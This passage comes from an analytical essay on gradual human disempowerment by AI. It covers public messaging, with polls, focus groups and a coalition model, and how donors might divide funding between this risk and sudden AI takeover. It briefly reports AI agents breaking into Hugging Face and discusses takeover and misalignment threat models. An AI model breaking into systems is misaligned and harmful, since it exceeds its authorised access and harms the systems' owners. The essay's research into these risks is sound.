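The result for existential risk may also be out of date, because the survey was nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. To support its warnings of catastrophe, the first script cited similar warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

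The second script described the break-in instead. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them. The firm also changed other parts of the script and had no control group, so the break-in may not be the only reason for the different response. Still, hearing about a real incident seems to have persuaded people who were not persuaded by famous names. Campaigners have no such incident to describe when they explain a gradual loss of influence in which nobody suffers.

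The focus groups also tested a message about dependence, which claimed that AI is making people dumber. It did poorly because users didn't think this was happening to them, although they worried about children. When Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", the score improved a lot. Warning people about their own dependence may be difficult because they have to notice a change in themselves. "Dehumanizing" avoids this problem, but it is so vague that two people could agree with it and want completely different laws.

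### Whether talk of extinction does harm

Some critics think extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom.

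The researchers showed three groups of participants five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

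Existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines |
|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, first experiment (five-point scale) | Up 0.18 |
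| AI's capability to cause them, third experiment (five-point scale) | Up 0.12, possibly by chance |
| How much they would matter, second experiment (ten-point scale) | Down 0.42, a borderline result |
| How much they would matter, third experiment (ten-point scale) | Up 0.11, probably by chance |

The fall of 0.42 is what the critics would expect. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and anyone who tests that many will probably find a few effects that aren't real. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

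The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. A reader can become more worried about both risks at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI can't spend it on hiring software. The researchers also did not ask about a gradual loss of influence, which could seem mild to people who have just read that AI might kill everyone.

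A bigger problem for the extinction message is that people can believe it without making it a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, only about 2% both expected extinction and made AI a top issue. That is about 7% of the people who expected extinction (2 out of 27), hardly more than the 6% among voters in general. These estimates are rough because the percentages are rounded, but convincing more people that AI will kill them would apparently do little by itself to raise AI's rank.

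Frightening language could also put people off. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, recalls that some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an obvious interest in a calmer debate, but he has good reason to object to treating doom as inevitable, because people who think they can't stop something have little reason to try.

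### Why people wait until it is their turn

A message also has to reach people whom AI has not yet affected. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) describes how, in 2022, some digital artists saw AI as a threat to their living while others thought the danger was exaggerated and waited. A year later, AI art had improved so much that many artists lost income. People in other professions, who might have been next, mostly did not help them.

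The paper models this as a conflict between a "pro-human" movement, which wants AI to assist people without replacing them, and a movement that wants to replace them. Later campaign declarations have used the same label. Each movement may consist of one united group or several separate ones, and the groups fight a series of battles. Let *m* be the number of groups in the pro-human movement, *n* the number on the other side, and *s* the other side's total strength relative to the pro-human movement's. The pro-human movement wins each battle with probability

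*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *sm*/*n*)

It wins the whole conflict if it gets *n* battles ahead before it falls *m* battles behind. Suppose the other side is five times as strong and has ten groups:

| Groups in the pro-human movement | Chance of winning each battle | Chance of winning the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.1% |

Against a much stronger opponent, the movement does best if it is completely united. But uniting costs each member something, such as money or time, and the people AI hasn't affected yet may prefer not to pay. A member joins only if

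(increase in the chance of winning) × (value of winning to her) > cost

In this example, uniting two groups raises the chance of winning by a third. If a lawyer values winning at $30,000, she should be willing to spend up to $10,000 helping artists. If she values it at only $3,000, she should spend no more than $1,000.

Park and Tegmark identify five attitudes that make people wait. Some people care little about their future, some underestimate how much they would lose, and some expect to gain from being on the other side. Others believe that defeat is certain, or that victory is certain. People who hold either of these beliefs have no reason to help, because they think their help can't change the result. A campaigner should therefore avoid presenting the loss of influence as either unstoppable or easy to fix.

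Comfort makes it harder to build a coalition because people have less to gain from winning. The lawyer has a strong reason to help if she expects to lose her practice and her house. But if she expects generous compensation, winning may be worth only $3,000 to her. She may then wait, even if she has noticed what is happening to the artists, and have no work left to withhold by the time she changes her mind.

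The Hollywood screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, for example, did not wait. During the strike, the actor and writer Justine Bateman warned that the unions would not have the same leverage in three years. After 146 days the writers won protections against AI, and the paper suggests their success helped the actors win their own.

The model should not be taken too literally, because it assumes that any single member can block a larger alliance, which is rarely true of real coalitions. The evidence for it is mainly historical examples, including Napoleon's campaigns, and the authors call this evidence preliminary. They also call people who expect to benefit from AI replacing human work "collaborationists". Some of those people may be right about their own interests, and insulting them seems unlikely to win them over.

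### When a popular message leads to the wrong remedy

A campaign about jobs, which seem the obvious theme, could succeed without giving people any more influence. Suppose a port loses $2 million each day its 1,000 dockworkers strike. The port automates, and a jobs campaign then persuades the government to pay the dockworkers their old wages for life. Their incomes haven't changed, so they have lost their main reason to complain, but they have also lost their leverage because a strike would now cost the port nothing.

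In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said that if people's only income came from the state, many might feel forced to become full-time activists, because getting more money for their group would be the only way to get ahead. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the government would have little reason to listen to these activists.

Voters would rather the government create jobs than give out money, but new jobs don't necessarily solve the problem. Blue Rose Research tested a script for an "American Stability Plan" that promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI. The plan also protects their income up to $250,000 and their home, and guarantees their family's healthcare, as long as they are willing to work. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for it. The firm analyzed experiments with more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI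 increased support for Democrats more than other topics did.

Such a plan preserves workers' leverage only if other people need the work they do. Former dockworkers who become nurses can still strike effectively because hospitals need them, but if the government pays them to plant flowers that nobody needs, they have no more bargaining power than if it just sent them a cheque.

Income support is not a complete solution, but that is no reason to oppose it. Dockworkers with no wages and no support would be poor as well as powerless. Support that arrives before the port automates could even increase their leverage, because a worker who can pay her rent can stay on strike longer.

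Something similar happened with plastic waste. Park and Tegmark describe how the plastics industry created a group to promote recycling, although scientists had warned its executives as early as 1973 that sorting plastic was infeasible. Recyclers successfully process less than a tenth of plastic waste. But recycling gave worried people something to do, and it divided them from environmentalists who wanted companies to make less plastic. Likewise, AI companies might rather pay a tax that funds generous benefits than accept rules that let people refuse their products.

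A campaigner can avoid this trap by imagining that her message succeeds completely. She should ask what law a sympathetic legislator would pass in response, and whether that law would help people who were losing their influence but not their income:

| Message | Likely remedy | Would it preserve influence in a comfortable future? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Safety tests, an off switch, or a ban on the most advanced AI | A ban might, but a safe and well-contained system could still replace people |
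| Jobs | Income support or new jobs | Income support would not; jobs would if other people needed the work |
| Children | Age limits and liability for harm | Hardly, though children might grow up less dependent on AI |
| Dependence on AI | Regular practice without AI at school and work | It would preserve the skills people need to take over, but not their right to do so |
| Self-government | Binding public votes on where institutions use AI, and working alternatives to it | Yes, if people could afford to use the alternatives |

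Messages about protecting children from AI can be popular but do little to prevent a gradual loss of human influence. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies and found that about 80% wanted Congress to hold AI companies liable for harm to children. In an experiment that randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, both Trump and Harris voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured such a law. The law could protect many children, but it would do almost nothing about, for example, a tax office that officials could no longer run without AI.

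### The case for starting with jobs anyway

Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that campaigns about everyday harms could stop at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots. But they argue that broader laws need public pressure first, because politicians won't act against powerful companies without it. They hope that separate worries about AI will combine into one political cause, as worries about air quality, wildlife and energy combined into "the environment". Public anger about suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks.

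This argument is strong when AI ranks so low among voters' priorities, since campaigning for even a perfect remedy won't achieve much if nobody cares about it. But it is more convincing for sudden takeover than for gradual disempowerment, because a model that passes every audit could still replace a whole profession. Laws that grew out of concern about chatbots would need further changes to protect people's leverage.

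A campaigner may not have to choose between a popular message and a useful remedy. Participants in Engagious's first round of focus groups supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If support for a policy doesn't depend much on the argument for it, a campaigner could talk about jobs and ask for a more useful remedy than income support. The screenwriters did this when they used their worry about work to win rules on how studios could use AI.

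Requiring employers to report when AI causes a layoff is a modest demand that already has wide support. In the survey by Toscano and Stone, 76% of voters agreed with it. Such a law wouldn't preserve any jobs, but it would start a public record of how quickly employers stop needing people, which would be useful even if every worker who lost a job were fully compensated.

Campaigners would need to make these demands early. A government that has just spent heavily on income support may think it has dealt with the problem, and the people receiving the money may agree.

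### What campaigns chose in 2025 and 2026

The best-known warning of human extinction from AI in 2025 was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The book brought the argument to a wide audience, and NPR (2025) gave its listeners a reading list that included a short version of the argument and a rebuttal. The warnings continued the next year, when Irving (2026) told *Time* readers in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that he saw "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI.

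In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a statement that addressed both extinction and self-government. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that development would be safe and "strong public buy-in". Its supporters included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Presidents Obama and Biden. The requirement for public buy-in is more relevant here, because the public could refuse consent even to a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. But the ban would not cover the many less capable systems that could gradually replace people.

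Politicians mostly talked about money and corruption. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress and governorships in which Democratic campaigns paid for messages about holding technology companies to account, spending $60 million by some estimates. The most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, while some candidates talked about children or the dangers of AI. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and openly supports the Democrats, so it had reason to stress how widespread these messages were.

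In the last days of the campaign, Democrats also spent $4 million on advertisements to test anxiety about AI in a few competitive House races, according to *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026). The party won both houses of Congress, but voters had many other reasons to choose it, so the result doesn't show that these messages worked.

Opposition to data centres might do more for people's influence than the advertisements suggest. AI companies need land, electricity and planning permission, so a town's consent is one of the few things they still need from ordinary people. Of the policies Engagious tested, only giving citizens more say over data centres would directly increase local people's power. The others, such as government safety tests and an emergency off switch, were mainly meant to keep AI under control. But a town's leverage is limited, because the company may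 find a neighbouring town that agrees.

Gradual disempowerment rarely reached a mass audience. Mowshowitz wrote that he had been trying to explain a version of it for a while "with little success" before Kulveit and his co-authors published their paper. When CBS News reported on it in October 2026, it began the article with digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI. This was sensible, because readers who find extinction too remote to imagine may have one of these assistants on their phone.

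The headline was less suited to the subject. It called gradual disempowerment a "doom scenario" that "may be the hardest to stop", which uses the language of extinction and could discourage the people it alarms. The page also carried a video about AI as an extinction threat, a subject the same network had covered a few weeks earlier in CBS News' *AI risks*. "Doom" probably attracts more clicks than "loss of bargaining power", but a reader who expects doom may feel relieved to learn that she could lose her influence and still live comfortably.

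The article's author held a fellowship from a nonprofit that funds journalism about AI, so this one article is weak evidence that newsrooms would spend their own money to cover a story without victims or a dramatic event. The fellowship doesn't make the reporting less accurate.

### Describing a loss of self-government

Pollsters have come closest to testing a message about self-government by using a politician's words. Toscano and Stone showed people quotations about AI without naming the speakers. In one, Senator Josh Hawley said that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and accused it of helping to put a rich and powerful elite in charge. Among voters, 44% agreed. Only a quotation from Pope Leo XIV, asking AI developers to show moral discernment, had a larger margin of agreement over disagreement.

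This is encouraging, but Hawley's statement combines work, liberty, dignity and dislike of the rich, and any of these could explain its appeal. It also describes power concentration more than gradual disempowerment. Blaming a rich elite gives people a villain, which helps get their attention. But if a campaigner convinces them that the elite is the whole problem, they might be satisfied with taxing or replacing it, even if the new owners left just as many decisions to AI.

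A more accurate message might be: "AI may soon run your town well. Should you still be able to vote to run it differently?" This message still applies if the system works and nobody suffers, so readers can't refute it by pointing out that they are comfortable. It also suggests a remedy, which is to keep the power to vote for a change. But many people may answer yes and then forget about it, because the message doesn't include a reason why the question is urgent.

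Campaigners may exaggerate the risk to make it seem more urgent. The script for the American Stability Plan says that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years and gives no source. The forecast might work well in an advertisement, but if most people still had jobs five years later, they would have a reason to ignore the next warning. A campaigner can truthfully say that researchers disagree about how likely gradual disempowerment is, and that people may have less power to change course by the time they know who was right.

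Researchers could use one study to test which message makes people act and which remedy they then support. They could randomly show each person a message about jobs, extinction or self-government, then offer a choice of two real petitions, one for income support and one for a legal right to overrule AI in public services. People could also sign neither. Comparing the total signatures for each message would show which one made the most people act. If the jobs message got the most signatures but nearly all of them were for income support, campaigners would know that they had to ask explicitly for the right to overrule AI.

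## Dividing money between slow and sudden risks

A study of petitions or a yearly drill in a few hospitals would cost very little compared with what donors already spend on AI safety. Hardly any of that money is specifically for gradual disempowerment. A donor deciding whether to give more to work on gradual disempowerment has to compare it with sudden takeover, and the comparison depends on a few numbers that nobody knows well.

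### What donors pay for now

The main charitable funders of AI safety gave about $550 million in 2025 and may give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, based on the sum of estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants. Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, accounts for $400 million of the first total and $1 billion of the second. These numbers are rough. For example, the 2026 estimate of $350 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy is double what it moved in the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to one another.

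Governments and companies also provide money. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its partners have assembled £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Researchers submitted more than 800 applications for the first round, and the institute announced 60 grants.

We have no reliable figure for how the total divides between sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment, because the digest sorts money by funder and many grants would be hard to assign to either risk. The programmes closest to gradual disempowerment are mostly about power concentration. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes 13 projects, including an index of how AI helps governments concentrate power. Its call for proposals also mentioned a future with no human in charge, and invited work on what agency people would have once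 nobody valued their labour.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, comes closer in one of its twelve priority areas. It asks for research on governments that live on income from AI and so no longer depend on citizens for money, a main worry of Kulveit and his co-authors. But applicants had to focus tightly on a small group gaining control over everyone else, so a study of how everyone might lose influence would have been a poor fit. Longview also wanted useful results within months, which suits a legal analysis better than fifteen years of drills.

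The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, has separate tracks for freedom and fairness, both partly about concentrated power. It also has a round for enhancing people's bodies and minds so they can keep pace with AI economically. Enhancement is an unusual way to preserve people's leverage, but it addresses the reason they might lose it. Outside AI safety, the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes funding for groups that work on labour, civil liberties and accountability.

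| Programme | Money | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Up to $4 million | Power concentration |
| Longview Philanthropy, 2026 | Usually $100,000 to $2 million a year per grant, with no total given | Power concentration |
| SFF, freedom and fairness tracks, 2026 | $2–4 million each | Concentrated authority and wealth |
| SFF, human enhancement round, 2026 | $2–4 million | Keeping people competitive with AI |
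| Humanity AI | More than $18 million | Present harms to workers and citizens |

Annual spending might come to a few million dollars if we count only work on everyone losing influence, or several tens of millions if we count every programme in the table.

Other funding calls are further from the subject. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* offered seed funding for work on power concentration and coups that use AI. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was for work on catastrophic risks. The extreme risks Coefficient had in mind included permanent disempowerment "by misaligned AI", though people might also lose their influence to AI that did what its owners wanted. Coefficient also set aside $10–30 million for health and wellbeing as AI advances, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That programme could succeed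 completely even if people were powerless, as long as they were healthy and comfortable.

The Alignment of Complex Systems research group, which led the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors, does not appear to publish how much it spends on the subject.

### Why the amount is small

Funders may be unsure what to pay for. Duvenaud told Wiblin that research on sudden loss of control was still massively underfunded in absolute terms, and that work on gradual disempowerment was even more underfunded in relative terms but "way harder to make progress on". He thinks the main remedy is better institutions, which nobody opposes and plenty of people already work on. He thinks those people neglect redesigning institutions with the help of language models and on the assumption that failure could mean people lose nearly everything.

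Funders may instead think other risks are larger, as Davidson does with his tenfold estimate. Power concentration is a strong candidate for the same money. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment. The estimate combines gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, but a funder who believed it would have a good reason to fund work on power concentration first.

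A third possibility is that funders put off work on gradual disempowerment because it seems less urgent while nobody is suffering. This is the hardest possibility to detect from outside, because these funders make the same grants as those who have thought carefully and prefer to wait.

The 80,000 Hours profile gives four reasons for doubt, which cover most of these explanations. Funders who doubt that a catastrophe is likely or would be very bad have reason to rank other risks higher. If there are no good solutions, they have nothing worth funding, and if advanced AI will solve the problem later, they can wait.

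80,000 Hours labels the profile "exploratory" to describe how deeply it has looked into the problem, so it would be wrong to cite the label as a low ranking. It is very uncertain about the probabilities but thinks some people should probably be working on the issue. The profile is not fully independent of the funders, since Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and appears on its list of places to do this research.

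Two other explanations concern who decides. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that many organisations could not find another majority funder if Coefficient left, so low funding for a subject may reflect the judgement of a few people. Much of this giving comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Funders who would welcome a handover to AI would see little loss to prevent, but funders who honestly doubted the solutions would make the same pattern of grants.

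A funder could learn a lot by offering $10 million for work on gradual disempowerment alone. If few credible applications arrived, the field would be short of ideas and people. If many arrived and the funder still preferred to spend the money elsewhere, it would presumably consider other risks larger or easier to reduce.

Researchers could also ask grantmakers to estimate how likely a gradual loss of influence is, how large it would be, how much money would help, and how late work could usefully start. If these estimates justified much more funding than the grantmakers gave, low perceived urgency would become a more likely explanation. To test for it directly, researchers could show each grantmaker one of two proposals, chosen at random, with the same estimates. The people who lost their influence would become poor in one proposal and stay comfortable in the other.

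### What the next dollar would do

The first grants on a problem can pay for the best ideas, so later ones usually achieve less. A simple way to include this is to assume that each doubling of spending prevents the same fraction of the expected loss. The good done then grows with the logarithm of spending, and dividing by current spending gives the value of adding a little more:

value of the next dollar = probability × loss × tractability ÷ current spending

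Tractability here means how much of the risk a doubling of spending would remove. Suppose that sudden takeover has a probability of 10%, would cause a loss of 1 and already receives $200 million a year. Gradual disempowerment has a probability of 5%, would cause a loss of 0.3 and receives $5 million. These figures are invented. If both risks are equally tractable, tractability cancels out, and with spending in millions the comparison is:

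sudden takeover: 0.10 × 1 ÷ 200 = 0.0005

gradual disempowerment: 0.05 × 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.003

The next dollar does six times as much good if it goes to gradual disempowerment rather than sudden takeover, but most of the total should still go to takeover. The advantage shrinks as spending on gradual disempowerment rises, and it disappears once each risk receives money in proportion to its probability × loss × tractability. If the figures in the example are right, the best division of the $205 million is about $27 million for gradual disempowerment and $178 million (87%) for sudden takeover.

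The answer changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Change to the invented figures | Good done by the next dollar on gradual disempowerment, compared with takeover | Best share of all the money for gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 times | 13.0% |
| Loss of 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 2 times | 4.8% |
| Probability of 1% instead of 5% | 1.2 times | 2.9% |
| Probability of 1%, and tractability a fifth lower | 0.96 times | 2.3% |
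| Tractability a tenth as high | 0.6 times | 1.5% |
| $30 million already spent instead of $5 million | 1 time | 13.0% |

If gradual disempowerment has a probability of 1%, it is ten times less likely than takeover, which is roughly in line with Davidson's estimate. Work on gradual disempowerment would still have a slight advantage, but the next dollar should go to takeover if that work were more than 17% less tractable than work on takeover, and nobody can estimate tractability that precisely. Someone who keeps the probability at 5% should switch to takeover only if gradual disempowerment were more than six times harder to reduce, which could easily be what Duvenaud means by "way harder".

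Tractability is also the input with the least evidence. People have at least argued in detail about the probability and size of the loss, but hardly anyone has tried a remedy and measured its effect.

Current spending matters almost as much, and the total depends on which work is counted. If $30 million of work on power concentration and workers' rights also protects everyone's influence, gradual disempowerment already receives its best share, and there is no particular reason to give it the next dollar. Duvenaud's point about institutions suggests that current spending is even higher, since people have long spent money on courts, elections and public debate.

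The formula is least reliable when spending is very low, because it treats the first dollar spent on any problem that is at all tractable as infinitely valuable. In practice, a new field may need several trained people and a shared way of measuring progress before it produces anything useful, so the second $5 million could do more than the first. The formula also leaves out the harm caused by delay, which could favour spending on either risk. It is more useful for identifying which disagreement matters than for concluding that one cause is six times better than another.

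### Work that helps with both

A donor can sometimes fund work that reduces both slow and sudden risks. Davidson treats gradual disempowerment more as a useful way of looking at misalignment and power concentration than as a separate risk, and in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he finds the versions that depend on one of those two problems the most convincing. If he is right, much of the money already spent on them also helps prevent gradual disempowerment. This is more plausible for research that makes AI truthful than for research that keeps AI agents inside a test environment, because a well-contained system can still take over a profession.

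Several of Longview's priority areas could reduce both risks. If governments had to keep records of what their AI systems did, inspectors could use the records to look for sabotage and to see how often officials made a real decision. AI tools could give every judge, journalist and legislator's assistant something like an expert research team, which would help them check an AI system's claims whether the system was deceiving them or had become too complicated to follow. Drills could also reduce both risks, because a tax office that can collect taxes without its usual AI system is safer if the system turns against it and has more bargaining power even if it doesn't.

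Better forecasting might also help. Duvenaud described a project with Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, to train a language model only on text written up to about 1930. The researchers could check how much probability the model gave to real headlines from 1940, and improve their method until its forecasts were good. They could then apply the same method to a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast 2035. Most forecasts about AI lack a real test like this. But people's labour was valuable throughout the twentieth century, so a method that predicted 1940 well might still fail if labour lost its value.

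Work on two risks usually does less for each than specialised work would. Suppose a joint project is 60% as effective against each risk as a specialised project that costs the same. If the next dollar does equal good on either risk, the joint project achieves 120% of what a specialised one would. It is the best choice as long as a dollar on gradual disempowerment does between two-thirds and one and a half times as much good as a dollar on takeover. In the original example, a dollar on gradual disempowerment does six times as much good, so the joint project would achieve 4.2 times as much as takeover work, but a specialised project on gradual disempowerment would achieve six times as much.

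Joint work is therefore a good choice for donors who think the two causes are close, as they are in the table when the probability is 1%. This does not justify labeling a project "gradual disempowerment" if the donor would have funded it anyway.

### Research now, larger programmes later

Someone who doubts that gradual disempowerment has a remedy still has a reason to fund research on whether one exists, because the answer could improve later, larger grants. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and accepts the original invented figures, except that it sees only a one-in-four chance that gradual disempowerment is as tractable as takeover. If it isn't, the foundation expects work on it to achieve nothing. If the foundation had to spend everything today, the best split would be about $2.8 million for gradual disempowerment and $7.2 million for takeover.

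It could instead spend $3 million on research that settled whether work on gradual disempowerment is tractable, then give the remaining $7 million to that work if it is, or to preventing takeover if it isn't. On average this would prevent about 13% more loss than dividing the money today. Real research rarely gives such a clear answer, and people might lose leverage while they waited for it. But $3 million is a lot for a first study. The Future of Life Institute expected its projects to cost $100,000 to $500,000 each, so $3 million could pay for six to thirty of them.

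Far more money may soon be available. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since done so, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, but donors who want to spend large sums on gradual disempowerment in a few years will need projects that can use that much funding, and hardly any exist today.

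Coefficient already applies this reasoning in global health. It is giving more now partly to create projects that later donors can expand (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The comparison with gradual disempowerment is imperfect because donors already know how to prevent malaria and can count the deaths. The equivalent preparation for gradual disempowerment would be to train researchers, develop ways to measure human influence, and test whether drills keep people able to overrule AI.

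Much of the wealth behind AI safety depends on leading AI companies, so a crash in their value could leave donors unable to fund a large programme they had postponed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely these companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent, who would have guessed higher, reported an estimate of 10% from Claude. Another suggested that money might matter less after such a crash. This is plausible for gradual disempowerment, since a slump in AI would probably give people more time.

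If AI companies thrive, donors will have plenty of money, but much of it will come from fortunes that grow as AI replaces people. Some of those donors may sincerely want to protect human influence and still find it hard to pay for rules that would slow their own companies' sales. Funders could reduce this problem by starting a research programme now and agreeing in advance what results would justify a larger one. For example, they could promise $30 million if hospitals that had run drills for two years proved clearly better at overruling their AI systems than similar hospitals that hadn't.
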